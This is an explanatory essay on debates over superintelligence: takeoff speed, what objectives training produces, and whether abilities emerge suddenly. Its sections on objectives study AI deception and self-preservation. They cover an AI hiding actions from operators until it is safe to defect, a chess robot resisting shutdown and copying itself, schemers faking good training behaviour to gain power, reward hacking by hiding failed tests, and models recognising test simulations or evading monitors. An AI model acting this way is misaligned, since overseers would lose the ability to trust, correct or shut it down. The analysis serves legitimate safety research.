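Computer scientist and author Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to create a superintelligence, or even whether it is possible. If it is, he says, it is many key innovations away, though he doesn't say which ones, and larger language models won't be nearly enough. In his view, AI companies cover this gap by claiming that their models will work out the rest, which he calls a science-fiction trope from the 1960s. He does expect reckless experiments to cause harm, mostly through hacking.

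Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, calls the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). His main evidence is that language models can pass the bar exam and write code but are useless, he says, with signals such as video from industrial sensors, and that there are still no domestic robots (*LeCun at RAISE*, French Tech Journal, 2026). His central idea is a "world model", which predicts what state the world will be in after a given action. A system with a good world model can compare the predicted results of many actions before it acts. He thinks a system must learn this model from video, audio and other noisy data. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is trying to build systems that understand physics, keep lasting memories and make plans (Smith, 2025).

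Mathematical results from late 2026 severely test these views. On 20 November, ten weeks after Newport's essay, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said Claude had far outpaced him near the end. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis from December 2026, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

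These results refute any version of the claim in which language models can only rearrange what people already know. They are much weaker evidence against LeCun's complaint. A proof requires no video and no understanding of how objects move, and a computer can check every step, so mathematics, like Go, is unusually easy to train on. But a system could greatly exceed people in nearly all cognitive work without being able to load a dishwasher, so the absence of domestic robots is weaker evidence against superintelligence than LeCun suggests.

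Newport may well be right that scaling alone is not enough, but companies also use reinforcement learning and keep inventing methods. If several innovations are still missing, that is a weaker reason to expect a long wait than it was when only people could supply them. Proving a famous theorem is not the same as inventing a new way to learn, but it makes the idea that AI could help invent one hard to dismiss as a trope.

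His first premise, that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, also proves less than it seems to. Developers did not know how to write a program that could discuss law or write poetry, but training produced one anyway. Yudkowsky made a related mistake in his 2008 debate with Hanson, where he recalled telling an enthusiast that he was "emphatically not" using neural networks. He listed running them on a computer as powerful as the brain among the ways people fool themselves into thinking they can build AI without understanding intelligence, though he allowed that some methods of that kind, such as simulating evolution, would eventually work.

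The missing-invention view rules out only an accident caused by scaling up present methods. Nobody can predict when someone will find the missing method. Byrnes agrees with LeCun about language models, but he expects superintelligence to arrive very suddenly after that discovery.

### Gradual causes, abrupt effects

In his reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse system will come first, but he denies the third step, that this system must have almost as large an effect. He says that a nearly critical nuclear pile preceded Fermi's critical one by only an hour, and that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower. He also says that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in Go.

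He gives an example in which the abrupt change comes from the situation. An AI has objectives its operators would reject, and its ability to hide its actions from them improves smoothly. When it can hide 95% of its actions, it still has good reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it. Once it is very sure it can hide all of them, it can act on its objectives, so its behaviour changes suddenly despite the gradual improvement in its ability.

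Yudkowsky also thinks world economic output would give little warning of superintelligence. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would barely speed up its release if trials and approvals take up nearly all the time, and an AI that could build houses would still need planning permission. He expects the economy to grow at an ordinary rate until an AI no longer needs anyone's approval.

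One of Yudkowsky's weaker examples is Amazon. He asks where the earlier company was that had 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value. But in markets where most customers choose the leader, a slightly better product can sell far more, so a gap in market value is not evidence of a gap in ability. Events since 2021 have also favoured Christiano on one point. Yudkowsky challenged gradualists to describe an AI that would be general enough to matter economically but not to go much further. Language models at least partly fit that description, and Newport notes that millions of programmers now use agents built on them. However, world output has come nowhere near doubling in four years, so Christiano's own test is still unresolved.

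Yudkowsky does not expect anyone to build a general AI as a by-product of something else. He thinks building one on purpose is easier than building one by accident, and that a project aiming for it will get there first. In his account, the surprise would be how soon the system arrived and how capable it became.

Even if the gradualists are right, people may have little time to react. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2023 forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years, and becomes far better than people within another year. The forecast involves no sudden leap, but many laws take longer than that to pass.

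*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that steady AI progress could also have little visible effect on the economy until late. Suppose AI produces 0.1 units of output in an economy where everything else produces a constant 100, and that AI's output triples every year. Total output is 108 after four years, 173 after six and 319 after seven. AI's growth rate stays constant, but someone watching only the total would see little change for four years and then a near-tripling in the next three. This example falls almost exactly on the boundary of Christiano's test. If AI grew slightly faster, the first one-year doubling would begin well before any four-year doubling had finished. A commenter on the piece gives a fast takeoff a 40–50% chance, but places nearly all of that probability close to the boundary, and under 10% on anything like an instantaneous leap.

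### The factual questions in dispute

- Do abilities appear abruptly as models get larger, or do they only look abrupt because of how researchers score them?
- Can a sudden change within one training run affect a model's abilities broadly, or only on narrow tasks?
- How well can developers predict what the next model will be able to do from the ones they already have?
- Is one missing ability, such as lasting memory, holding back all the others, or does progress depend on thousands of small improvements, as Hanson believes?
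- Can present methods lead to superintelligence? If it takes a new one, how long would people have between its first promising results and a system beyond their control?
- When AI does AI research, does each improvement make the next one easier or harder to find? The evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI's help.
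- Would developers recognise a system just short of the dangerous level, and would they have years to act on what they saw, or days?

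## Three views of the objectives an unplanned system would have

If a company created a superintelligence by accident, the outcome would depend heavily on the system's objective. Nobody would have chosen that objective with such a powerful system in mind, so researchers try to predict it from general facts about intelligence and training. Some expect it to be unsafe unless developers do a lot of careful work. Others think that training on human text and feedback tends to produce safe or nearly safe objectives. A third group doubts that a trained model would have any stable objective.

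### Unsafe by default

The pessimists rely on two claims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something a system pursues for its own sake. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
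2. A system can use this skill in the service of any end.
3. Becoming more intelligent does not force a system to swap its ends for better ones.
4. So a superintelligence could have a final goal as odd as counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island.

Critics mostly attack step 3. They argue that if there are moral facts, and anyone who understands them wants to act on them, a sufficiently intelligent system might become good by learning enough. Bostrom replies that a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever ability is needed to fully understand morality. He adds that a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh any motive that came from new beliefs.

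Even if the thesis is true, it is only about what is possible, not which goals training is likely to produce. Bostrom thought it was probably easier to build a system that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. But he wrote this in 2012, before language models had detailed knowledge of what people value.

The other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, builds on Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). It says that systems with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones:

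1. Suppose a system has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. For almost any such goal, the system is more likely to succeed if it still exists later, still has the same goal, and has more knowledge and resources.
3. A sufficiently intelligent system will recognise this.
4. So it will tend to protect itself, resist changes to its goal and acquire resources, whatever the goal is.

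In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently capable robot would try to prevent that. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

A modest goal doesn't necessarily stop a system from acquiring more resources. Suppose a system's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and it has made them. Bostrom argues that if checking has no downside and the system has nothing better to do, it could keep acquiring resources to count them again, because each count makes it slightly more certain that there are 32.

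There are exceptions, including several that Bostrom lists. A system among equally powerful rivals might gain little by trying to expand, and one with good advisers might not need to become more intelligent. The condition in step 1 matters more than these exceptions, because a system whose objective covers only the answer it is currently writing gains nothing by surviving after it finishes that answer.

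When the thesis does apply, good behaviour is weak evidence of a good objective, because a system may cooperate only until it would gain more by turning on people. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that behaves well until it can hide its actions.

### How training could produce an optimiser

These arguments are about systems that choose actions to achieve a goal, which developers don't usually program neural networks to do. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training would produce such a system anyway. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that compares the consequences of possible moves is an optimiser. A bottle cap isn't, even though it keeps water in a bottle,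 because its designer did all the searching. A learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimiser", is a neural network that came to search in this way because doing so improved its performance in training.

Their main argument is about variety. Training can tune a network's responses to each kind of situation, or it can make the network better at searching for a response on the spot. It has to divide the tuning among all the situations, whereas the network can apply its whole capacity for search to the one it is in. Hubinger and colleagues put this into a simple formula:

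improvement per situation = (P − f(x))/N + x

P is the total selection that training can apply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the range of networks still in play. N is the number of situations that need different responses, x is the amount of searching the network does, and f(x) is the cost of finding a network that can do that much. Suppose P is 10,000 and, purely for illustration, f(x) is x²:

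| Number of situations | Best amount of search | What tuning adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 |

With ten situations, almost all the improvement comes from tuning. With 200, the best network relies entirely on search.

Hubinger and colleagues also expect learned optimisers to be more likely when a network is large, can store intermediate results, and has to predict people, who are optimisers themselves. Pressure towards compact solutions also makes them more likely, since a general method for solving mazes can take up less space than a list of the turns in one very long maze. Pressure to answer quickly makes them less likely. Training must also be able to produce the optimiser through small steps that each improve performance, which could be difficult if half a search algorithm is useless.

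Developers have since moved closer to several of these conditions. Their models are much larger than those of 2019, write out long chains of intermediate reasoning, and are trained on a wide variety of tasks. This makes learned optimisers more plausible, but Hubinger and colleagues stress that no one understands the conditions well and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network is an optimiser.

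A learned optimiser might also have the wrong objective. Suppose a company rewards an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the agent that seeks red things will go to the chair, navigating as skilfully as it did in training.

An accident would make such a mismatch more dangerous, because developers build their tests and safeguards for the system they expect. They might put a moderately capable agent in a simulated office and watch whether it tries to copy itself. A far more capable system could recognise the simulation, and developers would then learn very little from a clean result. An automatic monitor that could follow everything the previous model did might also miss what the new one was doing.

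### Counting the possible objectives

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines an argument that training is more likely to produce an unsafe objective than a safe one. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later. To scheme, a model would have to understand that it is in training and have a goal that reaches beyond its current task. Scheming would also have to be a good way of achieving that goal. If these conditions hold, the counting argument goes as follows:

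1. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. If developers reward it for collecting gold coins, it has to value gold coins, the reward itself, or something very closely tied to them.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, making staples or spreading happiness, because it scores well only as a means to power.
3. So schemers have far more of the possible objectives that fit the training.
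4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith is wary of step 4. Knowing that a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one doesn't tell you where Bob had dinner, because he may prefer Mexican food. Training may likewise favor some goals over others, sometimes strongly. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal that scores well. If each training step can halve the range of remaining goals, about 100 steps' worth of pressure against scheming would cancel that ratio. He informally estimates that a large run may have more than a million steps.

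He does find a looser version of the argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so people should take the possibility seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human, understands its situation, pursues goals coherently, and has gone through ordinary training on long, realistic tasks.

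Training might avoid schemers because scheming takes extra computation. In a rough example, Carlsmith supposes that a model needs 10 of its 10,000 available steps of computation, or 0.1%, to work out that good performance serves its long-term goal. A schemer might save some memory by having a simpler goal, but he estimates the saving at no more than a millionth of the model's parameters, or 0.0001%. The share of computation used is a thousand times larger than the share of parameters saved, though it isn't clear that the two are comparable.

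*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) rejects the looser version as well, because the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything general. One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible sums. Nearly all the functions that get those 992 right give nonsense for the rest, so by this kind of counting the network should almost certainly have memorised its examples. Yet it could solve sums it had not seen.

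Researchers have deliberately made networks that fail to generalise. These scored almost perfectly on their training examples but below 53% on new ones, where guessing would have given 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many of these networks but ended at one that scored 98.5%. Belrose and Pope conclude that training strongly favours some networks over others, and that counting the possible networks can't show which. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

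Evan Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, replied that a basic mathematical mistake invalidates their whole argument. Critics say it counts functions when it should count the possible settings of a network's parameters. Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of memory. If memorising the examples takes 900 bits, the other 100 can hold anything, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ versions of the network that memorise. If a general rule for addition takes only 200 bits, there are 2⁸⁰⁰ versions that use the rule. Those versions are 2⁷⁰⁰ times more common, so by this count, networks should be expected to generalise.

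The corrected count avoids absurd conclusions about addition but doesn't give a clear answer about scheming. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that a schemer could be simple to specify, because its goal could be whatever random data was in the relevant part of its memory. The commenter accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, but thinks this may matter very little. A model's success at addition doesn't show whether it is scheming, since a schemer would also do well on new problems until it had a chance to gain power.

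*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show how counts can mislead. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is drawn at random. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

- If you choose two random points on the circle and join them, the answer is 1/3.
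- If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the answer is 1/2.
- If you choose a random point inside the circle as the middle of the chord, the answer is 1/4.

All three methods treat every possibility as equally likely, but they divide the possibilities differently. In the same way, the share of objectives that are safe depends on how someone lists them.

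A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* objects that safe objectives would be rare on almost any list of possible objectives. The author replies that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but selection can still make legs common. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, though less the further the count departs from how developers train models.

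The counting argument justifies a high probability only if training has little tendency to favour safe objectives over the many unsafe ones that would earn the same reward. Belrose and Pope's argument depends on whatever makes networks good at unfamiliar sums also favouring safe objectives, even in systems that understand their own training. Neither side has shown that its assumption is true, so very high and very low probabilities both look overconfident.

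### Safe or nearly safe by default

Optimists can also argue directly that language models will pick up human values, because they learn so much about people from human text. In *Alignment By Default*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2020) notes that networks that learn to predict their data often develop a simple internal marker for "tree", such as the activity of a single artificial neuron, without being told to. He thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that keeps the information that matters at a distance and drops the rest. The presence of a tree makes a difference to someone in the next field, but the exact position of each molecule in it doesn't. No network can keep track of every molecule, so good predictors will tend to use such concepts. Wentworth expects the concept of a human being to be another natural abstraction, and human values to be part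 of it.

A system can know what people value without working towards it, just as a con artist can know what his victim cares about. Wentworth hopes that when developers later train the model on examples of what people want, the easiest way for it to score well will be to use the concept of human values it already has. This won't work if the examples are too poor to point to human values. It could also fail if they reveal too much about how the developers collected them, because the model may learn to satisfy the collection process instead, for example by telling raters what they like to hear.

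Wentworth gives a 70% chance that models trained for prediction will develop a simple representation of human values, and a 10–20% chance that later training will then use it. His overall estimate is about 10%, or perhaps half that in the long term, so he presents this as a possible but unlikely route to safety. He later raised the 70% to at least 85% for the things people care about, but was less certain that human values themselves are a natural abstraction.

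Belrose and Pope are far more optimistic. They think training shapes behaviour directly, so the best guide to a model's goals is the behaviour in its training data. If the data show people helping customers honestly, a model that imitates them well will act like someone who wants to help customers honestly. They see reinforcement learning as a kind of imitation too, in which the model copies its more successful attempts and avoids its less successful ones.

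This is less reassuring if some of the successful attempts involved cheating. A programming model that earned its reward by hiding a failed test would copy that behaviour as well, even though its developers had chosen only the reward.

Belrose and Pope also say that training, like evolution, only needs to produce systems that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet. But evolution is an awkward example for them, because natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, yet many people now choose to have few children or none. South Korea's fertility rate has fallen below one child per woman. Human abilities created circumstances that natural selection had not prepared us for. The comparison is loose, because natural selection shapes brains only indirectly, through genes, while training adjusts a network's parameters directly. Still, a system far more capable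 than its makers expected would be especially likely to meet situations its training did not cover.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a more recent essay on the optimistic side, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for offering an extended metaphor about evolution instead of a theory that data could refute. That criticism of their method is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that training produces safe objectives. Cases in which a small correction worked support the optimists better. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, and says researchers fixed this by moving the coin in just a couple of percent of training episodes. However, those researchers could see the mistake and had time to fix it.

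### No stable objective

Other people think it is a mistake to look for one objective inside a language model. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, describes such models as simulators of many possible characters. The same model can continue a text in the voice of a kind doctor or a murderer, depending on how the text begins. The characters have objectives, but the model doesn't have to share them, just as the laws of physics govern people with opposite aims without having aims themselves. Companies train their models to produce the character of a helpful assistant, but unusual inputs can still bring out others.

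Belrose and Pope reach a related conclusion, that a model's skills need not serve any common purpose. They think a model learns many habits, each triggered by certain situations, and that people may then describe the resulting behaviour as if it served a goal. They compare it to a frog that snaps at flies. Most of the little black dots around the frog are flies, so we could say either that it aims at flies or that it aims at black dots. Belrose and Pope think there is no precise fact about which is right. On this view, a model might be brilliant at breaking into computers and hopeless at managing a long project.

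Belrose and Pope argue that even an objective built into a system may not determine what the whole system does. In their example, a language model suggests plans for a hospital operation, and a second program picks the plan that looks least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They doubt that searching through vastly more plans would make the system start blackmailing the hospital's managers. They expect it to find a plan that exploits a flaw in the second program, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. The patient would still go without surgery, but the system would not be seeking power.

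Some behaviour is hard to explain without goals, though. Suppose a strike stops someone's train to Edinburgh, so they take a bus, and when the bus breaks down they hire a car. The assumption that they are trying to get to Edinburgh predicts their next move much better than a list of habits would. An AI that got around obstacles in the same way could be dangerous, whatever the right philosophical account of its goals.

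A developer can also build a goal-directed agent out of a model that has no lasting objective. A simple program gives the model a written goal, prompts it for a plan, carries out the first step on a computer, reports the result and prompts it for the next step. The program repeats this thousands of times and saves notes between rounds. The goal persists because the program supplies it each time. During a month-long task, a capable model may well work out that the task will fail if someone shuts the agent down, which is the same problem the chess robot raises. Belrose and Pope themselves treat the long-term behaviour of such agents as an open question.

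Reinforcement learning could similarly create a stable objective inside the model, since it rewards whatever reaches a result over a long series of steps. The lack of a stable objective is therefore reassuring only if neither training nor the surrounding software creates one. If neither did, an unexpectedly powerful model would be more like a tool, and its effects would depend largely on who used it and which character they got it to play.

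### Whether it would help to build the system on purpose

Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence would try to do. People could expect it to pursue the goal its designers intended, if they trusted the designers to have succeeded. They could expect it to inherit human goals if it began as a digital copy of a human brain. Otherwise, they could at least predict the intermediate goals that almost any intelligent system would pursue. The first method would fail after an accident, because nobody would have been designing a superintelligence. Optimists in effect hope that a system can inherit human goals from human text, though text is a much looser copy of a person than a digital brain would be.

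How much an accident matters depends on what careful designers could have achieved. Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster from any superintelligence trained with methods like today's. If they are right, a company that used these methods to build a superintelligence on purpose would do no better than one that built it by mistake, though an accident might make the disaster happen sooner.

In Belrose and Pope's view, an unplanned system should do little harm, because ordinary training already produces good behaviour. Wentworth's route to safety is more vulnerable to accidents, because it depends on people training AIs in various ways and keeping the ones that seem to do what they want, without anything going irreversibly wrong in the meantime. A large enough jump in capability could leave them with only one attempt.

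Accidents matter most to people who think the danger is serious but that careful work can greatly reduce it. To use invented numbers, a pessimist might put the chance of an unsafe objective at 97% after a careful project and 99% after an accident, an optimist at 1% and 2%, and someone between them at 10% and 40%. The person in the middle has by far the most reason to care whether training can produce sudden jumps, because an accident adds 30 percentage points to their estimate and only one or two to the others.

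Carlsmith is in this middle group, and some of the precautions he suggests depend on timing. Until a model understands that it is in training, it can't deliberately fake good behaviour, so developers can put it in situations that expose bad goals and train those goals away. Later, the same exercise might only teach the model to hide those goals. Developers would need to know roughly when the model gained this understanding, and if that happened during an unexpected jump, they could miss the chance to train bad goals away. He also suggests traps that give a model what looks like an opportunity to escape. These would work less well on a model much more capable than developers had planned for.

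People who build a superintelligence on purpose might not take such care, and in one respect building it on purpose could be more dangerous. A company that wants a system to manage long projects has a reason to train it on long tasks, and Carlsmith thinks such training makes ambitious, long-term goals more likely. If a model unexpectedly became highly capable after training only on short questions, its training would have done less to encourage those goals.

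## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. They argued that researchers could not predict these abilities by extending the trend from smaller models. This worries safety researchers because a larger model might gain a dangerous ability without warning. Critics reply that many of the apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the models.

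### What the first curves showed

Wei and colleagues gathered published results for five families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Models in a family share a design and differ mainly in size. Each prompt contained a few solved examples followed by a new problem, and the researchers plotted the scores against the computing power used in training. On eight tasks, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose well above it. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites a list of 137 such abilities.

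On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, as did Google's LaMDA models with fewer than 68 billion. Similarly, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects such as law and history, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

On one of the eight tasks, a test of word meanings, the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training task might be the cause. PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, without the changes they had proposed.

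Some techniques also worked only on large models. Getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but helped much larger ones.

However, these sizes depended on how the models were trained. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks that LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, had failed, perhaps because it had better training data. Another team soon got a model with 11 billion parameters to follow instructions. A developer who improves the training can therefore give a model an ability that previously appeared only in larger models.

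### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, suppose that the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as models grow. With the loss in bits, a model picks the right token with probability 2^(−loss). For an answer of L tokens with independent errors:

chance of a perfect answer ≈ 2^(−L × loss)

average number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − 2^(−loss))

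Suppose that each tenfold increase in size halves the loss, and that an answer has 20 tokens:

| Parameters | Loss per token (bits) | Wrong tokens out of 20 | Perfect answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 0.6 | 6.8 | 0.02% |
| 10 billion | 0.3 | 3.8 | 2% |
| 100 billion | 0.15 | 2.0 | 13% |
| 1 trillion | 0.075 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 10 trillion | 0.0375 | 0.5 | 59% |

As models get larger, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then climbs. The smallest model would succeed about once in 4,000 attempts, so it would almost always score zero on a 100-question test.

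The earlier 20-step task shows the same contrast. As reliability per step rises from 80% to 99%, the chance of completing the task goes from about 1% to 82%, while the average number of mistakes falls gradually from 4 to 0.2.

Gaps between the model sizes that developers train also make gains look more sudden. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores of 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, these models get about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. The second gain is still larger than the first, but it comes from making the model about thirteen times bigger rather than about twice as big.

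Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models then open to the public, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For longer answers, the share of perfect answers rose suddenly with model size, but the number of token changes needed to correct each answer fell smoothly. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

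They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that was the source of four of Wei and colleagues' eight main examples. Of its 39 preferred scoring rules, only four had produced any of the jumps on a hand-made list of emergent abilities, and two of those four accounted for more than 92% of the jumps. One gives full marks if the model's top choice on a multiple-choice question is correct, and the other if its answer matches the correct text exactly. Neither gives credit for being close. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers using the probability it had assigned to each option, its jumps disappeared.

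They also created jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result by requiring networks to classify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake.

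Researchers had found 92% of the jumps using those two rules. That doesn't mean 92% would vanish under a different rule. Schaeffer and colleagues could check whether jumps vanished only for models whose outputs they could get. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that the paper might resolve the concern about unpredictable abilities, but Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some earlier examples appear to be mirages, and that language models may still have emergent abilities.

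### When only complete success counts

Even if a smoother score shows gradual improvement, a sudden jump in complete successes can still be harmful when partial success has no effect. One false step invalidates a proof, and the owners of a computer network care whether an attacker gets in, not how many steps of the attack fail on average.

The smooth score could still give a useful warning, since someone who had tracked the reliability of each step, and knew how many steps there were, could have predicted the rise. But Wei and colleagues had already noticed on six BIG-Bench tasks that the loss on correct answers improved while the ordinary scores stayed near chance, and they could not tell from this at what model size the scores would start to rise. Choosing the right measure is even harder for a dangerous task that no model has yet completed, because the steps may be unknown.

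The steps of a real task are not independent either. If a model that gets 90% of steps right learns to correct half of its mistakes, its reliability rises to 95% per step, and its chance of completing a 20-step task triples from 12% to 36%. But one mistake can also make the next more likely, so the simple formula can be wrong in either direction.

### Thresholds that survive smoother scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and compared them by loss instead of size, since a small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

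On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were an English exam, a Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. On these four, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2 (about 3.2 bits per token). For the two exams, the researchers also measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct option. This measure can detect even a slight improvement, but it also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about the same value.

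Schaeffer's team had found smooth progress using another continuous measure, the Brier score. It is the sum of the squared gaps between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 if the option is correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, while one that gives a wrong option 100% scores 2. A model can therefore improve from 2 to 0.75 by becoming less confident, without getting better at identifying the correct answer. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the Brier score improved before the threshold but got no better than guessing.

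The curves change slope at these thresholds, but scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. The 2.2 threshold depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so other developers can't use it to make predictions about their own models. Du and colleagues add that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Networks start training with random parameters, so two networks of the same size trained on the same data can turn out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random starts at each size. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of networks that could add the longer numbers and one of networks that mostly failed.

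As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once the cluster of successful runs became the larger one. A researcher who trains one network at each size will usually get something close to the most common result, so they will tend to see a jump. With other random starts, the same experiment can give a smooth curve or a jump at a different size. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of each answer.

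The experiment did contain a real threshold, but it came before the point where most runs succeeded. Networks with a single layer never learned the longer sums, however wide the researchers made them. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Models much smaller than the one in which people first notice a skill may therefore be able to learn it.

Zhao and colleagues saw similar clusters in Qwen2.5, a family of language models. They made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, randomised the last layer of each copy differently, and trained the copies further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all of them did about as well as guessing or better. Some of the sudden progress on MMLU may therefore come from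 learning to answer with a valid letter rather than learning law or history.

You can't tell which cluster a model is in from its training loss. The losses of the 80 copies formed a single smooth hump, although their exam results split into two groups. A company that can afford only one very large run therefore depends partly on luck, because the large model might happen to learn something that none of the smaller test models learned. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a more extreme example of chance at work, in which changing one starting parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect a network as much as randomising all of them again.

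Nobody knows whether the largest models vary this much, because the experiments used small networks or retrained existing ones. Larger size made the exam results more consistent. Every copy of a model three times as big did about as well as guessing or better on the 10% mixture. In a test of English grammar, however, larger networks varied more. Networks with three layers scored around 70%, while most with six layers scored 100% and some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule for forming questions.

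### Many small jumps inside one smooth curve

The smoothness of the overall loss doesn't show that individual skills grow smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that training adds the most frequently useful skills first. They assume that the k-th most useful skill helps with a share p_k of all predictions:

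p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α controls how quickly the shares shrink, and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes them add up to 1. If each prediction depends on one skill, and has a loss of b without that skill and a with it, then a model with the first n skills has a loss of

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (α · ζ(α+1)) · n^−α

Take α = 1, with a loss of 1 bit before a skill is there and 0 bits after. The most useful skill helps with 61% of predictions, the second with 15% and the third with 7%. Adding up the shares of the missing skills gives:

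| Skills learned | Loss (bits) | Fall in loss from the last skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.00006 |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0000006 |

The hundredth skill appears all at once, but learning it hardly changes the loss. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the loss follows a smooth scaling law.

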